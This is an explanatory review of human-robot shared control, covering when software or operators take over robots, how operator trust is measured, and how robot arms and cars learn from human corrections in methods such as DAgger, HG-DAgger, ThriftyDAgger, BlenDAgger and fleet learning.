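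The improvement had drawbacks for operators, who spent 45% of the time driving by hand, up from 36%, and took 10.4 seconds instead of 7.9 to answer each question in a second task. The two programs did not differ significantly in total driving time. The researchers had specified in advance which problems each stretch contained. A real robot would have to recognise them with its own sensors, and its predictions would be only as good as that recognition.

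A fall in conflicts is also limited evidence, because the count does not show whether the operator or the software was right when they disagreed. Fewer conflicts could mean that the software was making better switches, or that the operators had stopped noticing bad ones. For example, the two operators who each followed a machine in 90 of 100 cases had very different results even though they disagreed with it equally often.

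One participant in the study by Ramesh and colleagues agreed that the new switcher was better but preferred the original because its silly errors were easy to spot and correct. The participant worried that the new one would make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect." Ramesh and colleagues take the remark as an argument for making such software more transparent. If the software gave a reason for switching, such as "rough ground ahead," the operator could at least check it against the camera picture.

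In *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (2018), Jiang and Odom use the progress of the search, instead of the robot's speed, to decide when the robot should step in. The software estimates whether the operator is examining the present area or moving to a new one, and how much of the surroundings the camera has covered. If the operator lingers in an area with little left to see, the robot takes over and heads for unexplored ground. An operator who stops to inspect something would count as searching, at least for a while, whereas the Birmingham switcher would detect only that the robot had failed to reach its goal.

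Jiang and Odom tested this with simulated operators who had to find ten victims. The robot's interventions significantly helped a novice, who moved at random, and an intermediate operator, who moved at random half the time. They made no significant difference to an expert who knew where the victims were, and the robot rarely interrupted that expert. The simulated operators only issued joystick commands, which the software could follow or override. They could not take back control, so the experiment left out the behaviour that had caused trouble in the university building. Jiang and Odom acknowledge that they did not address trust, and that trust may be harder to maintain when a robot takes control from people.

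### People who like to be in control

Part of the disagreement may come from the operator's personality. In the simulated experiment with 16 people, those who changed levels often with human-only switching also did so with mixed switching seven months later (correlation 0.85). The number of changes was not significantly linked to how well they drove, so habit or preference may explain many of the changes.

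One candidate is locus of control, a personality trait that describes how far people believe they control what happens to them. People with an internal locus think outcomes depend mostly on their own actions, while people with an external locus give more weight to luck, fate or powerful others. In their study of trust, Chiou and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with robots that blend the operator's commands with their own. Takayama and colleagues found that people with an internal locus took longer to complete an obstacle course. Acharya and colleagues found that strongly internal operators issued the most commands, many of which conflicted with the robot's.

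The trust study looked for similar effects in 20 operators. For ten of them, only the operator could switch the robot between manual and autonomous operation, while for the other ten the software could switch it too. When only the operator could switch, people with a more internal locus of control (a stronger belief that their own actions determine what happens to them) trusted the robot less, with a correlation of −0.67. There was no such link when the software could also switch. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people who dislike giving up control never see what the robot can do unless the software sometimes takes over anyway.

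The study's data fit this explanation poorly. Operators with human-only switching let the robot drive 80% of the time, slightly more than the 77% in the other group, so they had plenty of opportunity to see it drive. How long they let it drive was also unrelated to their locus of control. The study compared the trait with about nine measures in each group, and chance alone would produce roughly one significant result in 18 such comparisons.

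The sample also included nobody with an external locus of control. Sixteen of the 20 participants had a strongly internal locus and four were average. Real robot operators may well be similar, as the researchers expect, but the study cannot show how someone with an external locus would respond when software takes over.

### Trust that started near the top

The same 20 people rated their trust after each of five runs. Trust in the robot rose significantly in the mixed group, from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5. In the human-only group it rose from 4.35 to 4.55, which was not statistically significant. People may have come to trust the robot because it could take the initiative, but these results do not establish that.

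The figures do not support that, because the rises were nearly the same, at 0.3 and 0.2 points. Ratings in the human-only group varied much more from person to person on the first run, which makes a rise of similar size harder to detect. Averaged over all five runs, trust was 4.71 in the mixed group and 4.39 in the human-only group, and this difference was not significant either.

The scale left little room for trust to grow, since a group that starts at 4.6 can gain at most 0.4, however much its members' confidence increases. Other ratings in the mixed group started lower and rose more. People's trust in their own ability rose from 3.75 to 4.5, and their sense of mutual understanding with the robot rose from 4.15 to 4.8. Those who reported better mutual understanding also finished faster. They may have learned how the switcher behaved and stopped working against it, or a run that went well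 may have made them feel that they understood the robot.

The trust ratings may have reflected the whole system and not only the robot's driving. The practice study and the trust study report on the same experiment, in which the software changed the level about once per run at first and less often by the end. Trust was therefore highest when the software made the fewest changes. Operators may have given high ratings partly because the software rarely intervened.

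These results do not show whether the operators' trust was appropriate. To judge that, the researchers would have needed to know which of the software's changes were good, and whether operators accepted those and reversed the rest. An operator who accepted every change and one who reversed every change could both have given the robot 5 out of 5. Three people in the mixed group lowered their ratings on the fourth run, and the researchers suspect that a few bad interactions caused this. They do not identify those interactions, so readers cannot tell whether the lower ratings were justified. For future work, the researchers propose collecting ratings just before and after each change, which would help. Later studies try to infer trust from the takeover itself.

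The robot's reliability would also have to vary by more than one 30-second burst of sensor noise per run. Desai and colleagues varied reliability in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), where operators could choose between fully autonomous and robot-assisted driving. According to Chiou and colleagues' summary of the results, drops in reliability affected trust less as time went on. Operators also took longer to switch back to autonomy after the robot recovered than they had taken to switch away from it.

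That delay is understandable, since an operator needs some evidence that a fault is gone. But during the delay, the operator is doing work that the robot could again do well, which is under-reliance. A single trust rating at the end of the run would combine the period when the robot deserved less trust with the period when the operator was slow to trust it again.

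## Robot arms that learn from an operator's corrections

Researchers who train robot arms use operators' corrections as training data, whereas the Birmingham switcher did not learn from being overruled. If an arm is about to miss a mug and the operator steps in, the software records the camera images and the operator's actions, then retrains the policy with these recordings included.

An arm usually starts with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, perhaps 50 runs in which an operator steers the arm through the task with a hand controller. An operator then corrects the arm to deal with what the demonstrations left out.

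### Why a copied policy drifts off course

The policy's actions determine which situation it faces next. If an arm reaches slightly too far to the left, the cameras show a view that appears in no demonstration, because the operator never reached that way. The policy is less reliable there, so its next command is likely to be worse. Within seconds the arm can be in a position for which the training data contain no example of the correct action.

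Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, each costing between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert gets into. Then

cost of the copied policy ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*

With an error rate of 1% per step over 100 steps, the worst-case bound allows up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra bad steps. That is every step in the task, so the bound guarantees nothing. Milder cases are also bad. If one slip puts the arm off course for good, the chance that it is off course at step *t* is 1 − 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, which adds up to about 37 bad steps out of 100.

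The remedy in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
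4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to the length of the task, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *uTε* + a constant

Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1. The same 1% over 100 steps then adds 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the task.

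However, the 1% error rate *ε* applies to the expert's tidy situations in the first bound and to the situations the learned policies reach in the second, where 1% is probably harder to achieve. The second bound also depends on mistakes being repairable. If the arm tips over a cup of marbles, even the expert cannot finish the task, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the second guarantee is no better than the first.

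### Operators who decide when to take over

Step 3 of DAgger is awkward for people, who must name the right steering angle for a car they are not driving and never feel its effect. Some versions let the expert's command through at random moments, which makes the controls feel delayed. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the operator take over completely and keep control until the trouble is past. The letters HG stand for human-gated, and the switching equation is

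executed action = *g* × operator's action + (1 − *g*) × policy's action

where *g* is 1 while the operator judges the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. Only the actions taken while *g* is 1 go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles. They trained a policy on 10,000 recorded actions, then improved it over five rounds with about 2,000 more per round. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy that only copied demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the test included too little driving to support firm conclusions.

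In simulation, DAgger's policy became unstable in the later rounds, when the software drove more of the time. The researchers suspect that the human driver gave worse answers because the controls felt delayed. If so, the policy was learning from errors that the training method had caused.

Human gating requires the operator to watch constantly and react quickly. If the operator takes over late, the recorded correction may show how to recover from a problem but not how to avoid it.

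### Robots that request a takeover

Kelly and colleagues also trained several networks side by side and measured how much their commands differed. They set a threshold based on the level of disagreement at the operator's later takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above that threshold as when it started below it. A robot can use a measure like this to decide when to call for help, so the operator can look away until then.

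*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes such a robot-gated system. The software calls the operator if its estimate of either novelty or risk is too high. Novelty is the disagreement among several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task from the present position, with later success counting for slightly less. Novelty alone is not enough, because an arm that has put a peg into a hole many times may still fail if it is slightly out of position.

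The operator chooses a target rate for requests, say 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that 1% of past situations exceeded. Because either estimate can trigger a request, up to 2% of those situations would trigger one. The conditions for returning control to the policy are stricter. The policy's command must be close to the operator's, and the estimated risk must be below its median in past situations. This gap between the thresholds makes takeovers longer and less frequent.

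Long takeovers make sense if switching takes time. Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

number of takeovers × (switching delay + actions per takeover)

with everything inside the brackets counted in time steps. Suppose the delay is 30 steps. Four takeovers of 20 actions each cost 4 × 50 = 200. Eight takeovers of 10 actions each produce the same 80 corrections but cost 8 × 40 = 320.

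Hoque and colleagues had ten people each look after three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on the concentration task by 58%.

A robot can also use the operator's corrections to learn when to ask for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a network learns to score the expert's actions near −1 and the policy's actions near +1 when they clearly differ from the expert's. It also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot requests a takeover when its next action scores higher than 95% of the policy's actions in situations from its own driving. As the policy comes to match the expert, fewer of its actions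 score high.

In simulated driving, the resulting policy completed 82% of trips, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. Each method had 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For HG-DAgger, that included time spent only watching, so it collected about 900 corrective actions, while the new method collected about 1,900. The comparison is fair if the operator's attention is scarce, but it does not show that the software picks better moments for corrections than a person would. Cai and colleagues tested no real people. Their expert was a neural network, which does not get tired or distracted, and they assumed that the expert always acts correctly.

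Neither kind of gating is mixed-initiative by Jiang and Arkin's definition, because only the operator can start or end a takeover in HG-DAgger and only the software can in the two robot-gated methods. Leaving takeovers to one side avoids the conflict for control that occurred with the rescue robot. But the published rules for the robot-gated methods give an operator no way to step in after noticing a mistake the software has missed.

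### Steering together

At a takeover, the arm's commands jump from the policy's to the operator's. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use blended control to smooth this out. The operator still decides when to step in, but from then on the arm carries out a mixture:

executed action = (1 − *α*) × operator's action + *α* × policy's action

If *α* were always 0 during a correction, this would be HG-DAgger. Instead, the software keeps recalculating *α*, the policy's share, from three quantities. *S* is the similarity between the two commands, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. *C* is the policy's confidence, from 0 to 1, which falls as the scene departs from the training data. *M* is how hard the operator pushes, also from 0 to 1. The target for *α* is *f*(*S*) × *f*(*C*), where

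*f*(*w*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*w* − *M* − 0.5)</sup>)

Suppose the policy commands a speed of 0.4 forwards and 0.3 to the left, while the operator pushes forwards at 0.3. The similarity is (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.8, so *f*(*S*) is 0.50. With a confidence of 0.9, *f*(*C*) is 0.73, and the target is 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.37.

The software then averages the target with the previous value of *α*. If the policy had full control at the previous step, *α* becomes (1 + 0.37) / 2 = 0.68, and the arm moves at 0.37 forwards and 0.20 to the left. If nothing else changes, the policy's share approaches 0.37 over the next few steps and the leftward speed drops to 0.11.

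Other pushes would give very different targets:

| Operator's push | *S* | *M* | *C* | Target for the policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, in a similar direction | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| The same push in an unfamiliar scene | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Hard, in a similar direction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Below 0.001 |
| Gentle, in nearly the opposite direction | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Below 0.001 |

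The policy keeps a significant share of control only when it roughly agrees with the operator, the scene is familiar and the operator pushes lightly. The software calculates separate shares for horizontal movement, height and rotation.

Two of the researchers corrected a real arm with each method, over five rounds of 15 attempts per task. The arm then worked alone in 20 trials per task. It scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of trials after training with BlenDAgger and 15% after HG-DAgger. It put a can away in a cupboard in 70% of trials (14 of 20) after BlenDAgger and 40% (8 of 20) after HG-DAgger. The cupboard gap could partly be luck, although BlenDAgger was ahead after every round on both tasks. The gains were smaller in simulation, and both methods levelled off at about 90% on an easy pick-and-place task.

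The exact blending formula seems to matter less than blending at all. After three rounds of training on a simulated coffee-making task, the success rate was 27% with the full formula, 15% with a fixed half share and 5% with HG-DAgger. The full formula most clearly benefited the operator, because the arm took about 0.20 seconds to follow the operator's command closely, compared with 1.15 seconds under the fixed share.

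Blending also means that the policy learns from a mix of its own action and the operator's correction. Training on the operator's part alone gave worse results. Smith and colleagues found that the blended movements were smoother and closer to the existing training data, which may make them easier to learn. But if an operator corrects a small error too gently, some of that error could enter the training data as part of the correct action.

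### How much work corrections save

If corrections improve a policy, the operator should have less to do as training goes on. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ARMADA* on four real tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They compared their system with Sirius, in which an operator watches the whole time and training gives extra weight to the operator's corrections.

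ARMADA automatically checks for failures by comparing the run so far with every demonstration, and raises a warning if even the closest one is too different. The warning joins a queue, and the next free operator takes over that robot. The detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% across the tasks, where accuracy is the mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it didn't interrupt. In one comparison on the mug task, it caught only 78% of failures and interrupted about 18% of successful runs.

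Before the operator takes over, the arm can return to an earlier position while someone puts the objects back. This deals with the mistakes that the operator can't repair, which weaken DAgger's guarantee. For example, the operator may be unable to hang up a mug that is lying on its side, so a correction that starts there teaches the policy little.

Over three rounds of trials, with retraining in between, ARMADA's human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Its success rate rose by 25.9 points, more than four times the improvement with Sirius. But ARMADA's intervention rate had more room to fall because it started higher, as rewinding requires more human help. When the researchers removed the rewinding, the policy improved noticeably less. Part of the advantage therefore came from people resetting the scene, which Yu and colleagues describe as a temporary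 solution.

The detector also lets one operator do more useful work. In 20-minute rounds, three robots running in parallel produced more than twice as much correction data as one robot.

After retraining, the policy still sometimes misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper had grasped a cup. Having an operator demonstrate the right movement for each position does not help much if the policy cannot tell the positions apart.

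Corrections helped much more in *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), where a two-armed mobile robot learned to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket. The robot's first policy came from recordings of people doing the tasks with hand-held grippers, which captured their movements but not the forces they used. It scored only 6.8% on a scale of task progress that gives credit for completed stages. Operators then corrected the robot in two rounds, each with 60 successful runs per task. Average progress rose to 50.7% after the first round and 79.8% after the second. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the next corrections could deal with later stages.

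That is a large improvement for 120 corrected runs per task. But the experiment had no group that received 120 more ordinary demonstrations, so we cannot tell how much of the gain depended on correcting the policy's own mistakes.

### Whose corrections?

The researchers who corrected the almond-scooping arm knew the system well. Smith and colleagues also collected corrections from 14 people with little experience of robots. When they trained the policy on the novices' HG-DAgger data, the arm's success rate at scooping almonds fell to 0%. The novices' blended corrections improved the policy on both tasks, though by less than the researchers' corrections had. Blending may protect a policy from clumsy corrections because the policy keeps part of the control. Its share averaged 57% during the novices' corrections.

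Novices also finished successful runs faster with BlenDAgger and spent fewer steps correcting. Their ratings of workload and of whether they knew when to correct did not clearly differ between the methods.

People without training may also find it hard to judge when a policy is good enough. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, to teach a simulated racing car. The participants gave demonstrations instead of taking over from the car, but they could watch it drive and then demonstrate the parts it got wrong. Half could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track", which a language model used to design the structure of the policy.

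Both groups' cars were about equally fast on the training track. On new tracks, the cars that were also taught with instructions were significantly faster, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they expected their cars to do there. A teacher who stops when the car looks good on one track may therefore stop too early. Zhu and colleagues excluded another participant as an outlier, whose trained car was slower than a car that only steered left.

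Recordings of the robot acting on its own can be just as uneven in quality. Smith and colleagues left out the parts of each run in which nobody had stepped in, because training on them made their physical arm perform worse. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on complete runs raised average progress to 79.8%, compared with 69.8% for the corrections alone. They used only successful runs, which may explain the difference. If a policy copies all its training data, a person or program must first separate the good actions from the bad.

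### Adding a score to the corrections

Reinforcement learning can do some of that sorting, because it scores actions by their results. In HIL-SERL, introduced by Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine in 2024, an arm practises on the real task and an operator takes over when needed. A classifier uses camera images to detect when the task is complete and gives a reward. The operator's corrections provide examples of what to try, but training favours the actions that lead to more reward, so the policy can move away from a clumsy correction and may find a quicker way than the operator's.

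RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. It first learns to estimate the chance of success in each situation, and then how much each action raised or lowered that chance. If the estimate rises from 60% to 75% after an action, for example, the action's advantage is 15 points. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the advantage as an extra input, so that at run time this input can be set to request the kind of action that had a high advantage.

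These methods still need an operator who can step in. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a further step, in which the robots themselves produce the improving actions.

### Ninety-six robots that learn from one another

The study used two-armed robots on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories. Training began with human demonstrations and corrections. Policies copied from the demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average. Operators then corrected a fleet of robots, deciding for themselves when to intervene, and this raised the average to 81.0%.

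After that, operators no longer corrected the robots. They only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The software kept the successful runs. For each failure, it took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searched the successful runs for similar moments. Training then used those moments more often, so the policy learned more from what other robots had done at the same point in successful runs.

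Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, in 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six operators who steered the robots by hand averaged about 81%, roughly the same as the policy trained on corrections. This fits the idea that a policy copying people will struggle to do much better than they do. The fleet method can do better because it copies only the attempts that worked.

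The researchers also trained policies with their own versions of RECAP and of a single-robot reinforcement learning method called RLT, both of which used further human corrections. These averaged about 86% and 85%. But RECAP had only one round of improvement and RLT only one robot, so the comparison shows little about what RECAP could achieve with more rounds or RLT with more robots.

More experience did not always help. The researchers kept the collection time per robot fixed, so a smaller fleet also meant less data:

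| Training data added | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet's own runs, 96 robots | Phone packing | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Fleet's own runs, 16 robots | Phone packing | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| The same, but drawing evenly on all successful runs | Phone packing | 79.2% | 64.2% |

Even training on successful runs made the policy worse when it sampled them evenly instead of searching for moments like those before a failure. With only eight robots, the full method also made the policy worse at phone packing and stool assembly. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not produce enough varied successes to match the failures.

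Human corrections collected from a single robot could also push success below that of the original copied policy on the three harder tasks, perhaps because the policy adapted to one machine and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped at first, but success then levelled off on two of those tasks and fell on stool assembly, possibly because the operators could not keep up with so many robots.

The fleet method removes the need for skilled corrections but still requires a lot of human work. The 96-robot run lasted almost seven hours, excluding lunch, or about 660 robot-hours. If each attempt and reset took five minutes, people would have had to reset the scene and mark the result nearly 8,000 times. They also had to monitor safety, and a robot or its software had a fault every 22 minutes on average.

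## Reading trust from the moment of takeover

The methods for training robot arms mainly use what operators do after they take over, but the timing of a takeover is also informative. A takeover can mean that the machine has just made a mistake, that the operator's trust has dropped, or both. Some researchers use the timing to estimate trust, and others use it to work out which of the machine's actions were wrong.

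### Estimating trust every three seconds

OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, is a statistical model that estimates an operator's trust in a robot while it works. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in full. The data came from 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. They could steer at any time by pushing a stick and hand control back by releasing it. Each did ten sessions of about a minute and rated their trust after every one. During the flights they also pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

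The share of a session in which operators took over correlated strongly with their trust ratings, while the drone's record of its failures correlated only weakly with them (p = 0.08). The study of ten rescue-robot drivers found no significant link between trust and takeovers, but this study had twice as many people and twice as many ratings from each. When operators repeated the same flights, they took over about as often as before, but their trust ratings changed. Takeovers alone are therefore not enough to estimate trust, and OPTIMo also tracks earlier events.

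It divides the flight into windows of three seconds and treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1. For each of 300 possible values, it stores the probability that this is the operator's current trust. In every window it updates those probabilities in three steps:

1. It shifts them according to the drone's performance. The expected trust is the previous trust + *a* + *bp* + *c*(*p* − previous *p*), where *p* is 1 if the drone is tracking the boundary and 0 if it has lost it.
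2. It checks each value against what the operator did. Values that make the observed takeover, or the lack of one, more likely gain probability.
3. It does the same with any button press or trust rating, allowing for some error in both.

The constants differ from person to person. For one participant, *a* was −0.0089, *b* was 0.0153 and *c* was 0.0029. Their trust should rise by 0.0064 in each window of good flying, fall by 0.0118 when a failure begins and fall by another 0.0089 in every further window until the drone recovers. A 15-second failure would lower trust by 0.047, and the drone would need 21 seconds of good flying to restore it.

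The chance that the same person takes over is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where

*z* = 131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9,887 × change in trust + 83.8 × *e*

and *e* is 1 if there is an outside reason to steer, such as a switch to a new boundary, and 0 otherwise. Suppose trust is steady and equally likely to be 0.82 or 0.85. The chance of a takeover is 92% at the lower value and 9% at the higher one. If the operator takes over, the probability of the lower value rises from 50% to 91%. If the operator does nothing, the higher value rises to 91% instead, so leaving the drone alone is also evidence.

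Small changes in trust have a very large effect in this equation. A drop of 0.004 makes a takeover almost certain, even if trust was complete before the drop. While trust is rising at its normal rate, a takeover is likely only if trust is below about 0.43. So for this person, a takeover is stronger evidence of a recent drop in trust than of low trust.

The term for outside reasons matters because people take over for many purposes, but it covers only the reasons a designer has thought of. A model like this would have classified the rescue-robot operators who took the controls to read a hazard sign as distrustful.

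Xu fitted the constants to each person's first five sessions and predicted the trust ratings in the other five. The average error was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with 150-second windows. Two older kinds of model, also fitted to each person separately, had errors of 0.32 and 0.76. However, the error of one of them fell to 0.14 when Xu fitted it to everyone's pooled data and added an outside measure of the drone's performance.

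An error of 0.12 is also less impressive if a person's ratings hardly vary. The predictions correlated significantly with the actual ratings for only a third of the participants, though with five test ratings each, a real correlation would be easy to miss. The predictions also used the trust buttons, so the figures don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

### Learning from the steps before a takeover

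A takeover can also show the machine where it went wrong. HG-DAgger, the human-gated method described earlier, trains only on the operator's actions after a takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Learning from Interventions* that this teaches a policy to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. A car could copy every recovery and still keep swerving towards the wall, because nothing in the training data marks the swerve as a mistake.

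Their method uses the whole run. The last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, count as bad. Everything the car did without intervention before that counts as acceptable, even if the operator would have driven differently. The operator's actions are examples for the car to copy.

The software uses these labels to learn a score *Q* for every action in every situation, where lower is better. Training penalises an acceptable action by max(0, *Q*) and a bad one by max(0, −*Q*), which pushes acceptable actions below zero and bad ones above it. A third penalty applies whenever the operator's action doesn't have the lowest score. The car then picks the lowest-scoring of 64 short manoeuvres. Spencer and colleagues proved that the first two penalties can be enough to learn to avoid takeovers, so in principle an operator with only an emergency stop button could train the car.

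They tested the method on a real car, a tenth of full size, that had to get round a sharp right turn.

| | Operator's steps before collision-free driving | All steps before collision-free driving | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| With labels from takeover timing | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The new method needed less data than HG-DAgger in simulation but more on the real car, where its advantage was smoother driving. HG-DAgger's training data consisted largely of sudden recoveries, and the resulting policy weaved from side to side.

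The labels are correct only if the operator takes over as soon as the driving stops being acceptable. In simulation, a programmed operator that stepped in too readily wasted effort, and one that rarely stepped in taught the car little. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) added a test with a programmed operator that judged similar-looking situations inconsistently. The car learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, because some bad situations had been labeled acceptable and some acceptable ones bad.

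Real people don't react to single bad actions as these labels assume. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were hardly worse than at other times. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed over a stretch of time, which is roughly the rule the Birmingham switcher used. When Teegavarapu and colleagues programmed a simulated operator to step in under the same conditions as these people, six learning methods ranked in the same order as they had in the sessions with real people.

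Teegavarapu and colleagues' training method gives the robot a bonus for actions similar to the operator's corrections. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass part of that bonus back to the steps before the takeover, so the robot would be rewarded for getting into trouble. They therefore keep a second estimate of value without the bonus and use it to judge what each step leads to.

Other methods interpret a takeover, or its absence, differently. *MILE* (2025) models why an operator chooses not to step in, instead of counting undisturbed driving as approval. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) applies each correction to situations the robot would probably have reached next. It assumes that the operator always corrects perfectly, but the eight people in the manipulation study did not.

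### A car that drifts for 30 steps

In a simple example, a car drifts 5 cm further to the right at every step. Each step counts as 0.1 of error, and the operator takes over once the error summed over the last 30 steps exceeds their tolerance. An attentive operator with a tolerance of 1 takes over at step 11, when the car is 55 cm off course. A distracted operator with a tolerance of 2.95 takes over at step 30, when the car is 1.5 metres off course and about to hit a tree.

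Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, use this account of takeovers, with a tolerance they call *α*. After the late takeover, three training methods would treat the run very differently:

| Part of the run | HG-DAgger | Last 15 steps count as bad | Learned cost (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, steps 1 to 15 | Ignored | Acceptable | Cost worked out from other runs |
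| Drift, steps 16 to 30 | Ignored | Bad | Cost worked out from other runs |
| Operator steers back | Copied | Copied | Copied |

HG-DAgger learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment. The 15-step rule is arguably worse, since it labels the start of the drift as acceptable. Extending the rule to 30 steps would fix this run but mislabel others. With the attentive operator, it would label 19 steps of good driving before the drift as bad. Zhu and colleagues tried labelling all 30 steps as bad, and it worked poorly.

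Their alternative is to compare segments of 30 steps. A segment that ended in a takeover must have cost more than one that didn't, provided the operator's tolerance was at least as high in the first. In the example, the drift cost more than 2.95. If an operator with a tolerance of 1 watched 30 steps of steady driving and didn't take over, those steps cost at most 1, less than the drift. If the tolerance was lower in the segment that ended in a takeover, we can't infer which segment cost more. For example, if the attentive operator stopped a small wobble and the distracted one let another segment pass, the second segment could easily have cost more.

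A neural network learns a cost for each step that fits these comparisons. If the costs in two segments add up to *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>, the network's probability that the first was worse is

e<sup>*C*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*C*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*C*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

Two segments with equal total costs each have a 50% probability of being the worse one, and if the totals are 3 and 1, the segment with the higher total has an 88% probability. Training raises this probability for the segment that really was worse. Steady driving also appears in many segments without a takeover, so its cost stays low and most of the cost falls on the drifting. The network also trains on the operator's actions with random errors added, where the correct cost is the size of the error. Without this added-error training, 99% of runs on a simulated highway failed.

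The policy then learns to copy the operator where the operator acted and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else, including at step 3 of the drift, where nobody has demonstrated the right steering.

Zhu and colleagues asked operators to grade each takeover from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a takeover too late to prevent a crash, because operators can't report their tolerance as an exact number. The operators supervised the car in three simulated driving tasks. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

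| Task | HG-DAgger | Labels from takeover timing | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The highway result is impressive, but the method had more information. It used the operators' grades and runs that nobody had supervised. Its failure rate on the highway was 50% without the unsupervised runs, and 58% when the software's rough guess at the tolerance replaced the operator's grade. Both are still well below 85%. The highway task also involved more than 2,200 takeovers, which is a lot of work for an operator. The method's advantage was much smaller at the intersection.

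A simulated walking figure was too hard for people to control, so a program supervised it and took over when its actions differed too much from those of an expert policy. After 150 takeovers, the learned cost function gave an average score of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger.

Zhu and colleagues also used the walking task to test the effect of delay directly. They trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of corrections that differed in how late the takeovers came. The score was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Walks ended early about three times as often after training with long delays as with short ones.

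### How a better policy could get worse corrections

Together, these findings suggest a loop in which operators trust a policy more as it improves, and so wait longer before taking over. From these late takeovers, the policy learns to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them. It would then stop improving while it still made mistakes that its operator had learned to put up with.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of late takeovers on learning, because the walking experiment varied the delay and kept the amount of data equal. But a program made those takeovers and used an expert policy to recover. People who take over late may also recover less well, which would make the harm to learning greater.

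Zhu and colleagues assumed the rest of the loop. They raised the target tolerance after a fixed number of takeovers to imitate an operator whose trust grows as the policy improves, and cited OPTIMo in support. The operator did take over late at times during the driving tasks, sometimes after failing to react in time and sometimes after seeing a mistake develop and waiting to see whether the car would correct it. Only the waiting looks like trust, and the grades record how late a takeover was but not the reason for the delay.

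OPTIMo gives limited support for reading trust from the moment of takeover. Its equations are built on the assumption that good performance raises trust, but the drone's recorded failures were only weakly related to the trust ratings. It also estimates whether an operator will take over in a given time window, not how long the operator waits after a mistake.

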